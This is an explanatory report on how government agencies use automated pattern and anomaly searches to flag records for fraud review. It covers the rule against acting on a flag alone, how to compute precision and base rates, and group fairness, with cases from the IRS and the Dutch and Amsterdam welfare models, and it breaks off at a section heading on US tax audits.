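# Using AI pattern and anomaly searches in government records without automatic decisions

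## What these searches are and what the rule says

Government agencies hold records on nearly everyone who pays tax, claims a benefit, bills a public health scheme or crosses a border. Many agencies run software over these records to find signs of fraud, error or crime. A pattern search looks through many people's records for features linked to wrongdoing, without starting from a named suspect. An anomaly search looks for records that are unusual for their kind, whether or not anything is wrong with them. The software marks the records it picks out for attention, and this mark is called a flag.

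Under a widely stated rule, officials may treat a flag as a lead, which justifies looking further but proves nothing by itself. They may not refuse a payment, reclaim a benefit, impose a penalty or take other adverse action based on a flag alone.

The older name for this work is data mining. According to the *Data Mining Whitepaper* (2025) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, analysts until recently used data mining mainly to describe data they already held, and a human decision-maker took over once a pattern emerged. Predictive models changed that workflow, but agencies that follow the rule are trying to keep the human step.

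### From database to flag

The Treasury Department's *2025 Consolidated Privacy and Civil Liberties Reports* (2025) describe a large working example, the Return Review Program, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to screen tax returns for refund fraud and identity theft.

The program first joins the tax return with the wage statements that employers filed, lists of prisoners, and dates of birth and death from the Social Security Administration. Some checks on the joined records need no model. For example, one set of rules compares the income documents that the taxpayer submitted with those that the employer submitted. Joining records also carries their errors forward. If an employer files late, or someone mistypes a number, the software finds a mismatch even though nobody has done anything wrong. The *Data Mining Report* (2006) from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Privacy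 Office warned that patterns found in inaccurate or incomplete data "may be meaningless or wrong".

The program then gives each return a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a greater potential for fraud, identity theft or other non-compliance. The IRS's techniques for this include decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression. In logistic regression, which is the easiest to follow, the model gives each feature of a return a weight, adds the weights of the features that are present to a starting value, and converts the sum z into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −4, a new bank account adds 2.5, and wages that no employer has confirmed add 2. A return with both features has a sum of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, while a return with only the new bank account has a sum of −1.5 and a score of 0.18.

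A threshold determines which scores produce a flag. At a threshold of 0.6, the software flags only the first of those two returns; at 0.15, it flags both. The mathematics doesn't determine the right threshold, so the agency has to choose one based on how many cases its staff can check and how many false flags (flags on records in which nothing is wrong) it will accept. Staff can't assume that a score of 0.62 means 62 of every 100 such returns are fraudulent unless someone has compared past scores with what investigators later found.

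Staff then receive the flagged records. At the IRS, a return that meets the set score tolerances or other criteria may go to an employee for examination. Employees confirm that a return is false by screening it, asking the taxpayer to prove their identity, or verifying the wages. Confirmed cases enter a tracking database, where criminal investigators look for schemes that run across many returns and may refer a scheme to a field office. The investigators start from returns that the taxpayer services division has already found potentially fraudulent and do not examine the scores directly.

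These searches don't have to produce scores. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), another part of the Treasury, gathers selected factors about a business on a dashboard and applies hand-written "business rules" to flag businesses that need more research. The bureau relies on the experience of its field and specialist staff to determine which patterns count as signs of a violation.

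### Learned patterns, anomalies and lookups

A learned pattern comes from past cases whose outcome someone has established. The IRS develops models from current-year examples of identity theft, other tax fraud and returns with no fraud. Engineers call such a model supervised because it learns from labelled examples. In the invented case above, the weight of 2.5 for a new bank account would reflect how much more often that feature appeared in the fraudulent returns than in the honest ones. The model has no examples of types of fraud that investigators have never confirmed, and any mistakes they made in classifying old cases pass into it.

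An anomaly search measures how far each record is from what is normal, so it doesn't need confirmed cases. In a simplified example, taxpayers in some income band give on average 3 per cent of their income to charity, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 2 percentage points. A return that claims 15 per cent is six standard deviations above the average, so a search for unusual deductions would flag it. The distance is the same whether the taxpayer invented the gifts or inherited money and gave it away. This kind of search can pick up a new fraud that no one has yet prosecuted, but it will miss a fraud so common that it looks normal.

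A lookup starts from a named person. When someone applies for disaster aid, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sends the applicant's name, address, Social Security number and date of birth to an outside company. According to DHS's *Individual Assistance Program*, the company checks that such a person exists, asks the applicant questions drawn from public and commercial records, and returns "pass" or "fail" to FEMA. Online and telephone applicants get the result within seconds. FEMA never sees the questions or the answers. The check concerns one person who has asked for aid, and it does not judge whether the applicant resembles past fraudsters. It can still do harm, because the application cannot continue until the applicant answers correctly.

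*Data Mining* (2011), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also distinguishes pattern-based queries, which look for data that match or depart from a set pattern, from subject-based queries, which retrieve information using an identifier such as a name or a licence plate. It adds that many systems combine the two. For example, the border screening system described in DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) compares travellers with both watchlists and patterns of suspicious activity.

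A pattern search tends to turn into a lookup of a person as soon as it finds something. The IRS says that its refund models score the characteristics of the return and do not directly use identifying details. Investigators use those details later to check who filed the return. Much of what they find from then on will depend on how carefully they treat the flag that prompted the check.

### What US law counts as data mining

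Congress wrote its own definition into a law that requires federal agencies to report on data mining every year. Under FindLaw's *Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007*, an online text of the statute, a program of pattern-based queries, searches or other analyses of electronic databases counts as data mining if it meets three conditions:

- A federal agency, or someone acting for it, runs the search to find "a predictive pattern or anomaly indicative of terrorist or criminal activity" by any individual.
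- The search is not subject-based, and does not retrieve information with personal identifiers of a specific individual or with inputs associated with a specific individual or group.
- The purpose is not solely to detect fraud, waste or abuse in a government agency or program, or solely to protect a government computer system.

The last condition excludes many searches. A benefits agency's search of its own claims is not data mining under the Act if its only purpose is to catch false ones, even if the software works exactly as described above and a flag can cause a family to lose its income. The exclusion applies only to searches done "solely" for such a purpose. Treasury reports the IRS refund filter as data mining, presumably because the filter also feeds criminal investigations. An otherwise identical filter used only to protect a benefit program could be left out of the reports.

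The DHS Privacy Office's *2007 Data Mining Report* (2007) used an earlier definition from a House report. That definition referred only to a "predictive pattern" and did not mention anomalies. It also applied only where at least one database came from outside the federal government, or where another agency had first acquired the information for purposes other than intelligence or law enforcement. The Act covers anomalies and drops the condition about where the data came from.

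Agencies can also interpret the requirement that a search not be subject-based in a way that excludes powerful tools. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, maintains in its *2024 Data Mining Report* (2026) that it does no data mining as the statute defines it. Its analysts do use link analysis, which starts from a known or suspected terrorist and works outwards to that person's contacts. ODNI holds that the definition does not cover this because the search starts from a specific individual, though it describes its counterterrorism analyses voluntarily. The distinction may matter little to someone three contacts away from the suspect. An agency that says it does no data mining may therefore still use software that picks out people nobody had suspected.

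The Act requires agencies to describe what they do, including any action they take against individuals as a result, but it does not contain the rule against acting on a flag alone.

### The question on the Homeland Security form

DHS asks its own staff a similar question, with fewer exceptions. In a *Privacy Impact Assessment*, an office explains how a system uses personal information. Question 3.2 of DHS's template for the document is whether the project searches a database "to discover or locate a predictive pattern or an anomaly". If it does, the office must "state how DHS plans to use such results". In the guidance beneath the question, DHS asks whether the new information will go into the person's existing record, whether officials who make decisions about the person will have access to it, and whether anyone will act for or against the person because of it.

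The question does not mention terrorism or crime and does not exempt fraud detection. A search for false disaster-aid claims would therefore need an answer here, even though the Act might not cover it. The template's model answer is less helpful because it describes a possible match to the terrorist watchlist, which a trained analyst then reviews. That is closer to a lookup than to a pattern search.

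Actual assessments use the same wording. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment* (2020) covers RAVEn, an analysis platform at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One planned tool would search for anomalies by identifying organisations that export sensitive material in ways unlike other organisations in their area. In its answer to question 3.2, the agency says at least one other analyst or agent reviews every analytical product before it enters a case management system as a lead, and agents then investigate further before "any concrete law enforcement action".

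That phrase leaves room for argument about when action begins. Elsewhere, the assessment says the agency trains its staff to verify RAVEn's information before basing any formal action on it, such as opening an investigation. On that reading, an agent must check the information before opening a case, not just before making an arrest. The agency was still developing the platform when it published these commitments, so they are evidence of its policy but not of what its agents later did.

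### How the Treasury's bureaus state the rule

Three bureaus state the rule in the Treasury Department's reports for fiscal year 2025, and they do not promise the same thing.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports that banks and other businesses must file on large cash transactions and suspicious activity. It takes no adverse action against individuals based solely on the existence or contents of those reports, because a report alone usually is not evidence of a crime, and showing a crime typically requires other data. FinCEN also runs algorithms that sort the reports and flag unusual filing patterns. The same reasoning would seem to apply to those flags, but FinCEN does not explicitly extend the policy to them.

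TTB also says that it does not rely solely on the information it gathers to take adverse action against any person or business, but it goes further and says that it verifies the information through research, investigation or audits "before any action is taken". Without a requirement to verify first, an agency could satisfy a ban on acting *solely* on a flag by adding one more weak item to the file, without finding out whether the flag was right.

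The IRS treats the results of its investigative query tools as "only leads" that require further steps to verify their quality. It also reports that it has no empirical data on how well searches with two of these tools work. Without such data, treating the results as leads is prudent, but it doesn't show whether the leads are good.

The IRS says its refund filter does not determine whether a return is fraudulent, but the agency also uses the program's analytics to stop suspicious refunds from going out automatically. Both statements can be true, because withholding a refund while someone checks it is an interim hold and not a finding of fraud. The taxpayer still waits for the money, so the rule, as the IRS applies it, limits accusations of fraud much more than it limits delays.

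All of these are the bureaus' own accounts of their work, written for Congress. An auditor would want to see case files before accepting them as accurate.

### Three claims inside the rule

The rule combines three claims, one about evidence, one about what officials owe people, and one about scale. A system can satisfy one and fail another, though the rule's defenders often treat them as a single claim.

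The claim that a flag is weak evidence may be false for a particular system. In fiscal 2025, data analysis identified 39 per cent of TTB's field revenue cases, and the bureau judged 70 per cent of those successful, compared with 50 per cent of cases that began with referrals, complaints and other traditional methods. These rates cover only cases that staff chose to pursue, so they don't directly measure the accuracy of raw flags. Even so, data analysis gave TTB better starting points than its older methods did, though three in ten of the resulting cases still failed. The IRS projects 98 per cent accuracy for its refund filter's leads, but that figure needs a close look before anyone relies on it. An agency can test whether its flags are weak evidence by measuring the system's precision, which is the share of flags that turn out to be right, and then checking individual flags against other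 evidence.

A person may be owed a decision by an accountable official even if the software is nearly always right. Someone who loses a benefit has reason to want an official who can explain the decision, hear an objection and change the outcome. When FEMA reclaims disaster aid, for example, several levels of staff and management review the case before the agency establishes a debt, and the applicant receives written reasons and has 60 days to appeal. Whether an agency meets this standard depends on later steps: deciding whether the flag already counts as a decision in law, giving reviewers the power and time to reject it, and telling the person enough to contest it.

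An automated search can repeat the same error across many records. An official who misreads one file harms one person, and a colleague may well read the next file correctly, but a faulty rule treats every matching record the same way. If it wrongly flags one record in a thousand and the agency runs it over ten million records, it produces ten thousand false flags, probably concentrated among people who share the feature that triggered the error. To test for this, an agency compares wrongful flags across groups and checks random records, including ones the software did not flag. It also monitors the search after launch and needs someone with the authority to switch it off. Reviewers who see one flag at a time may find each one reasonable and approve all ten thousand, so human review helps only if they notice that the same mistake keeps recurring.

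## Work out how often a flag is wrong

The weight a flag deserves depends on how often similar flags turn out to be right. That depends on how good the software is and how rare the fraud or error is among the records searched.

### Precision, detection rate and false-flag rate

Suppose a benefits agency searches 1,000,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are wrong. The search flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 5 per cent of the correct ones. These invented figures give the following counts:

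| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

The agency can calculate three rates from this table:

- Precision = right flags / all flags = 8,000 / 57,500 = 13.9 per cent.
- Detection rate = right flags / all wrong claims = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80 per cent.
- False-flag rate = false flags / all correct claims = 49,500 / 990,000 = 5 per cent.

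An official reviewing a flagged claim needs to know the precision, which is the chance that a flagged claim is wrong. Here it is 13.9 per cent, so about six flags in seven are false. People often expect the precision to be much higher because they confuse it with the chance that a wrong claim gets flagged, which is 80 per cent.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the two. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of all records that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate. Right flags make up d × b of all records. The correct records are a share 1 − b of the total, so false flags make up f × (1 − b). Dividing the right flags by all flags gives:

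precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In the example this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.139.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged record is wrong equal b / (1 − b) multiplied by d / f. Before the search, the odds that a claim is wrong are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, making them 16 to 99. If the software caught every wrong claim, the multiplier would rise only to 20 and precision to 16.8 per cent. If engineers instead cut the false-flag rate to 0.5 per cent, the multiplier would be 160. The search would then produce 4,950 false flags alongside the 8,000 right ones, so precision would be 61.8 per cent and nearly four flags in ten would still be false.

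A search with a precision of 13.9 per cent is still useful. Staff find a wrong claim in about one of every seven flagged files, compared with one in a hundred files opened at random. Analysts call this improvement "lift". A flag is therefore a good reason to open a file, but a very poor reason to cut off someone's benefit, because most flagged claims are correct.

Agencies and vendors also quote "accuracy", which usually means the share of all records that the software classifies correctly. In the example it is 94.9 per cent, but it would be 99 per cent for software that never flagged anything, because 99 per cent of the claims are correct.

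### When the target is very rare

With the detection rate still at 80 per cent and the false-flag rate at 5 per cent, precision falls quickly as the target becomes rarer:

| Base rate | Right flags per million records | False flags per million records | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 8 | about 50,000 | 0.016% |

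Terrorism belongs at the bottom of this table or below it. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, used this arithmetic to argue against searching for terrorists by pattern. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They cited a calculation that applies a test with 99 per cent accuracy to the US population of about 300 million to find the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The test would flag about 3 million people as potential terrorists. Even if it caught all 19 hijackers, only one flag in about 158,000 would be right.

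Jonas and Harper doubted that anyone could build software that raises fewer false flags. Models of credit card fraud learn from many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ in their planning and execution. They thought anomaly searches would do no better, because everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist can try to behave normally.

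Jonas and Harper also described a list compiled soon after the attacks by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. He searched for people with traits he thought suggested ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and ended up with 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. They stressed that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong. Five in 1,200 is still far better than chance, so the list had very high lift. But it missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, and Asher made it when the attackers and their methods were already known, so it is poor evidence that such a search could have found them beforehand.

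Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy research centre, answered them at a Senate hearing a month later. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), he accepted the arithmetic for a single search. In his example, a classifier that is 99.9 per cent accurate looks for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people and produces 2,997 correct flags and 299,997 false ones. But he objected that real systems work in stages. They begin with a group in which the target is less rare, screen it using few resources, and then apply a more exacting search only to the people still flagged.

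A second stage can greatly improve precision. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the terrorists who reach it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent people. Taipale's 302,994 flags would shrink to about 2,700 correct ones and 3,000 false ones, and precision would rise from 1 per cent to 47 per cent. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same shared address, the second stage will flag many of the same innocent people again, and precision will improve much less.

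Taipale argued that when there are too few attacks for a model to learn from, it can learn from preparations for them, such as identity theft, money transfers and front businesses, which are more common. But most people who commit identity theft are not terrorists, so the agency still faces the base-rate problem when it tries to pick out the few who are. He cited research on model systems in which staged searches greatly reduced false flags and missed almost nobody, though he said research on real systems was still needed.

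In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Its committee explained that fraud searches often work well because they use highly structured databases and people refine them through constant use. Counterterrorism analysts, by contrast, have to combine records of uneven quality to find people who are trying to hide. The committee objected to having software identify terrorists automatically, but it expected analysts to need software to search such large volumes of data.

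The committee also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programs then in use. Harper (2007), in his written answers for *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, had already complained that secrecy made it hard to tell which programs used data mining and whether it worked. Taipale was right that the arithmetic for one search does not rule out a staged system, but nobody had publicly shown that a staged system found terrorists in practice. He was close to his opponents on what a flag may justify, since he wanted agencies to use the results only to prompt further screening or investigation, never as proof of guilt or to trigger serious consequences automatically.

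### The IRS refund filters: 98 per cent or 48 per cent?

Tax refund fraud is much more common than terrorism, and the IRS has many confirmed cases to learn from. Even so, two official sources give very different accounts of how often its filters are right.

The Treasury Department reports that the Return Review Program had selected 1,595,827 identity-theft leads by October 1 of processing year 2025 (the year the IRS handles the return), with a "projected lead accuracy" of 98 per cent. The department reports the same rate for another 798,119 leads on other kinds of non-compliance.

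The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of the returns that the identity-theft filters selected in processing year 2023 were legitimate, and 52 per cent in 2024. The Journal of Accountancy's article on the audit, *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds but needs data earlier*, called these "false selections".

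| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Return Review Program identity-theft leads that the IRS projects to be real fraud, as a share of those leads | Processing year 2025, to October 1 |
| 52% | Legitimate returns as a share of all returns that the identity-theft filters selected | Processing year 2024 |
| 55% | The same | Processing year 2023 |
| 59% | The same, on average | Processing years 2018 to 2022 |
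| 1.4% | Legitimate returns that the filters selected, as a share of all returns filed | Calendar year 2024 |

Treasury's figure is a projected precision. TIGTA's figure is the share of flags that were false, which implies a precision of at most 48 per cent for 2024.

The figures cover different years and different systems, and TIGTA gives no false-selection rate for 2025. TIGTA examined selections from the Return Review Program, the Dependent Database, and a third source whose name is blacked out in the published audit. It counted 3.0 million selections in 2025 up to late November, almost twice the number of leads Treasury reports up to October 1.

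Both accounts could be right. If all of Treasury's 1.6 million leads were among the 3.0 million selections, 98 per cent of those leads were fraudulent, and nearly all of the other 1.4 million or so selections were legitimate, then roughly half of all selections would be false flags. Neither document says the false flags were distributed this way.

The number of confirmed cases is another reason for caution. If 98 per cent of Treasury's leads were real, the program had found about 1.56 million fraudulent returns by October 1, 2025. By November 27, the IRS had confirmed only 144,000 identity thefts among all the returns its filters had selected that year. It was still reviewing cases, so the number will rise, but it would have to grow more than tenfold to reach 1.56 million. Neither document gives a formula or explains how a return is counted if its filer never answers the letter asking for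 proof of identity.

The 2024 figures give rough limits for precision. The filters selected 4.4 million returns. TIGTA counts 2.4 million of them as legitimate, and the IRS had confirmed 185,000 as identity theft by late December, which leaves about 1.8 million unresolved. Precision was therefore about 4 per cent if only the confirmed cases were theft, and about 45 per cent if all the unresolved ones were too. (The 2.4 million legitimate returns are about 55 per cent of the selections, not 52 per cent, and TIGTA doesn't explain the difference.) An auditor would learn more from the numbers of confirmed, cleared and unresolved cases than from any single percentage.

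As context for the high share of false selections, TIGTA notes that those 2.4 million legitimate returns were only 1.4 per cent of the 163.5 million that taxpayers filed. Both percentages are correct, but an employee opening a flagged return should expect the higher one, because the 1.4 per cent describes the risk to an honest taxpayer.

The audit also shows that widening a filter can raise the share of false flags. In 2024 the IRS stopped excluding returns with a certain feature (also redacted in the published audit) from some of its filters. Selections of such returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share found to be legitimate rose from 22 to 50 per cent. The change therefore added about 114,000 selections that the IRS found legitimate and about 71,000 that it did not. At most 38 per cent of the added selections were right, compared with 50 per cent overall. An agency that looks only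 at the overall rate will underestimate how many false flags its latest change has caused.

The IRS has had high rates of false selection for years. In 2005 the National Taxpayer Advocate, an IRS official who represents taxpayers' interests, found that a flawed data-mining process was selecting too many legitimate refunds, as her *Despite Some Improvements, the IRS Continues to Harm Taxpayers* recalls. Between 2018 and 2022 the yearly false share ranged from 47 to 63 per cent, so the fall from 55 to 52 per cent is within the usual variation and may not be a lasting improvement.

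The IRS argues that proving their identity burdens taxpayers less than dealing with a fraudulent return on their account. That can justify a low threshold for temporarily holding refunds, but it wouldn't justify treating the affected filers as thieves.

### Comparison with older methods

A search with many false flags may still be better than the method it replaced. At TTB, the alcohol and tobacco bureau, 70 per cent of data-led cases succeeded, compared with 50 per cent of the others, so staff spent time on 30 unsuccessful cases in every 100 instead of 50.

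The Treasury Department does not say how many cases there were or what counted as a success. A gap of 20 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance among several hundred cases, but it easily could among a few dozen. The data-led cases may also have involved violations that are easier to prove. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same kind of business and judge the results by the same standard.

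The IRS ran something closer to that test before it replaced its older Electronic Fraud Detection System. Accounting Today's *IRS Return Review Program had mixed success in catching fraud* reports that the new Return Review Program identified more fraudulent returns in the tests, with a lower rate of false detections. An agency usually has to accept more false flags to catch more fraud, so improving on both is good evidence that the newer system was better. That improvement doesn't show whether either system was accurate enough to justify acting on a flag without checking it.

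### Why agencies rarely know the true error rates

Agencies mostly check the records that their software flags. In the million-claims example, staff who checked all 57,500 flags would find the 8,000 wrong claims and could calculate the precision. They would not know about the 2,000 wrong claims that the search missed, so they could not calculate the detection rate. If they had time to check only the highest-scoring flags, they would probably overestimate the precision.

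IRS estimates of refund theft have this problem. GAO's *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018) reports an IRS estimate that thieves tried to obtain at least $12.2 billion through identity theft in 2016 and that the agency stopped 86 per cent of it, a detection rate measured in dollars. GAO cautions that the true amount could differ because undetectable fraud is hard to estimate. If thieves also took money through schemes that nobody noticed, the real detection rate was lower.

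A second detection system can reveal some of the misses. During the early years of the Return Review Program, TIGTA found that other IRS systems had caught 54,175 confirmed identity-theft returns, with refunds of more than $313 million, that the new program had missed. This count is a minimum because it excludes fraud that every system missed.

A filter's measured accuracy also depends on which records are available when it is tested. TIGTA reports that by April 15, 2024, the IRS still lacked the payers' own statements for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension and similar income on one common form, so a filter couldn't compare those returns with the statements. If the agency later tests the same filter on complete records, the filter may look much more accurate than it was when the IRS had to decide whether to release the refunds.

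The difficulty with anomaly searches is deciding what counts as a correct flag. A flag for identity theft is right or wrong depending on whether the named taxpayer filed the return, but an anomaly search has no such built-in test. If the agency counts every unusual return as a success, the search will have a precision of 100 per cent even if it finds no wrongdoing. The agency has to decide what a flag should predict, such as a deduction that an auditor would disallow, and then conduct enough audits to find out how often that prediction is correct.

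Confirmed honest mistakes also need to be counted separately from fraud. GAO notes that non-compliance includes unintentional errors as well as intentional evasion. Suppose that, of the 8,000 correct flags in the example, 6,000 were honest mistakes and 2,000 were fraud. The search would have a precision of 13.9 per cent for wrong claims but only 3.5 per cent for fraud. A report that calls all 8,000 cases "fraud detected" overstates the evidence against everyone the search flags.

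A model learns from data that depend on whom the agency chose to check in the past. For example, two districts might each have 100,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are wrong. Inspectors check 10,000 claims in the first district and find 100 wrong, then check 1,000 in the second and find 10 wrong. If engineers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the model will learn that the first district is ten times as risky, though the error rates are the same. Its flags will then lead the agency to send more inspectors there, and they will find more wrong claims. Training only on checked claims would fix this simple case, but it wouldn't be enough if inspectors had picked claims that already looked suspicious. The same process can produce differences between groups of people.

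### Checking records at random

A random control sample partly solves this problem. The agency picks some records at random, flagged or not, and checks each one as carefully as it would check a flagged record. Reviewers should not know which records were flagged, because they might look harder at those.

The agency can measure precision by checking a fairly small random sample of flags. If it checks 1,000 flags from the million-claims example, it should find about 139 wrong claims. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, which is small enough to show that most flags are false.

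Measuring what the search missed takes more work because only 2,000 of the 942,500 unflagged claims, or about 0.2 per cent, are wrong. A sample of 1,000 would contain around two wrong claims, and a sample of 10,000 about 21. Allowing for chance, finding 21 would imply between roughly 1,150 and 2,850 missed claims, and a detection rate between 74 and 87 per cent. The agency could then also estimate the base rate and the false-flag rate, which it could not learn from flagged cases alone.

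The agency can get by with fewer checks if it samples more heavily from records that fell just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated. Suppose it checks one in 10 of those records and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each wrong claim it finds near the threshold then counts as 10, and each one elsewhere counts as 1,000. These weights keep the heavier sampling near the threshold from distorting the overall estimate. They also let engineers use the results to train the next model on cases that were not picked out as suspicious.

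Random checks burden people who aren't suspected of anything, so the agency should keep the sample as small as the measurement allows and the checks as light as possible. The sample also can't establish whether a mistake was deliberate, or reveal fraud that the inspectors would not recognise.

The method hardly works for extremely rare targets. If an agency investigated 10,000 people at random and found no terrorists, it could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 people were terrorists. That would allow for up to 90,000 terrorists in a population of 300 million.

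## Check which groups are flagged, and which are flagged wrongly

An agency that knows how often its search is wrong may still not know which people it wrongly flags. An overall precision of 15 per cent could mean 25 per cent for one group and 5 per cent for another. The agency can find out by calculating the same rates separately for each group and comparing them.

### Comparing two groups

The agency first has to choose the groups. Discrimination law supplies some of them. The UK's Equality Act 2010, for example, lists nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. The agency should also add any group whose ordinary circumstances resemble what the search looks for, such as recent immigrants, who often have new bank accounts and short address histories, as do people using stolen identities.

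Comparing only broad groups can miss differences within them. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited how Barcelona's public employment agency shortlists job candidates. Men and women had nearly identical results overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at only 79 per cent of the men's rate. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear in the data at all, though they made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce, so comparing shortlisting rates could not have revealed their exclusion. Rates for very small groups are less reliable. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the men's rate, but Galdón-Clavell had only 285 records for them and treats that estimate with caution.

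Suppose a benefits agency compares two groups of 100,000 claims each. In both groups, 1 per cent of claims are wrong, and the search flags 80 per cent of those. It also flags 4 per cent of the correct claims in group A and 8 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right flags | 800 | 800 |
| False flags | 3,960 | 7,920 |
| Flag rate (all flags / all claims) | 4.8% | 8.7% |
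| False-flag rate | 4% | 8% |
| Precision | 16.8% | 9.2% |

The search makes more mistakes in group B. Group B's higher flag rate doesn't show this on its own, because the group might have had more wrong claims to find, but the false-flag rates do. Someone with a correct claim is twice as likely to face a check in group B as in group A, and 3,960 more people with correct claims are flagged in group B. A flag is right about one time in six for group A and one time in eleven for group B. The detection rate is 80 per cent for both groups, so an agency that compared only detection rates would conclude that it treats them equally.

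When few claims are wrong, an agency can estimate the false-flag rate without knowing how many unflagged claims are correct. Dividing the false flags by *all* claims in each group gives 3.96 and 7.92 per cent, almost the same as dividing by only the correct claims.

The agency needs a random control sample to learn that 1 per cent of claims are wrong in both groups and that the search catches 80 per cent of them. The sample must include enough claims from each group. If staff check 1,000 random claims from each, they should find about 10 wrong ones per group, but they could easily find 7 in group A and 13 in group B by chance. An agency that relied on those counts would conclude that group B's claims were almost twice as likely to be wrong.

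### Why a search can't pass every test

In the example, the two groups have the same base rate, so the search is worse at judging group B, and engineers should try to fix the search. When the base rates differ, some inequality is unavoidable.

Suppose 1 per cent of claims are wrong in group A and 3 per cent in group B, and the search has an 80 per cent detection rate and a 4 per cent false-flag rate in both. People with correct claims then face the same risk of being flagged in either group. But precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 16.8 per cent in group A and 38.2 per cent in group B, because a higher share of group B's claims are wrong. If the agency wants precision to be equal, it could lower the threshold for group B until precision there falls to 16.8 per cent. Even if the detection rate stayed at 80 per cent, the search would then flag 12.2 per cent of the correct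 claims in group B, about three times the rate in group A.

Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper on scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and p for precision:

false-flag rate = d × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

If two groups have the same d and p but different values of b, their false-flag rates must differ, unless the search makes no false flags.

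An agency has to decide whether unequal false-flag rates or unequal precision (the share of flags that are correct) matters more. For a search that leads to a burdensome check, the false-flag rate matters more, because it measures the risk to people who have done nothing wrong. Equal precision matters more to the officials who rely on the flags. An agency that defends unequal false-flag rates by pointing to different base rates should use random checks to show that the base rates differ, because its records of past cases may only reflect whom it used to inspect.

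### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office used nationality directly when scoring parents' applications for a childcare allowance. From 2013, a risk model gave the applications scores between 0 and 1. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from applications that the office had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they had no information about why an application had scored highly.

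The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the office still held unneeded records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

By then the office had wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. It demanded back whole years of allowance, sometimes over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and drove thousands of families into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause. Investigators also stopped payments to all parents who used a childcare agency under suspicion, and officials read the law as requiring full repayment even for minor failings. These practices make it hard to say how much of the harm came from the model's scores.

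The regulator could condemn this model by inspecting its inputs. An agency that deletes nationality from the inputs would pass the same inspection, but its model might still flag foreigners more often, because income, address history and household size can all vary with nationality. Only comparing how often the model flags each group would reveal this.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

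Amsterdam's city government knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers had previously chosen them. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include nationality, gender or postcode. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Engineers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more and others less during training. The gap shrank, and in 2023 the city tried the model on live applications for about three months.

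In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so each group had few wrong flags and chance may explain part of the reversal. Another likely reason is that the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, so a correction that suited the old cases didn't suit the new ones. Either way, good results on past data did not predict fair results in use. Amsterdam learned this because it measured wrong flags by group during a trial it was willing to end.

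### US tax audits by race

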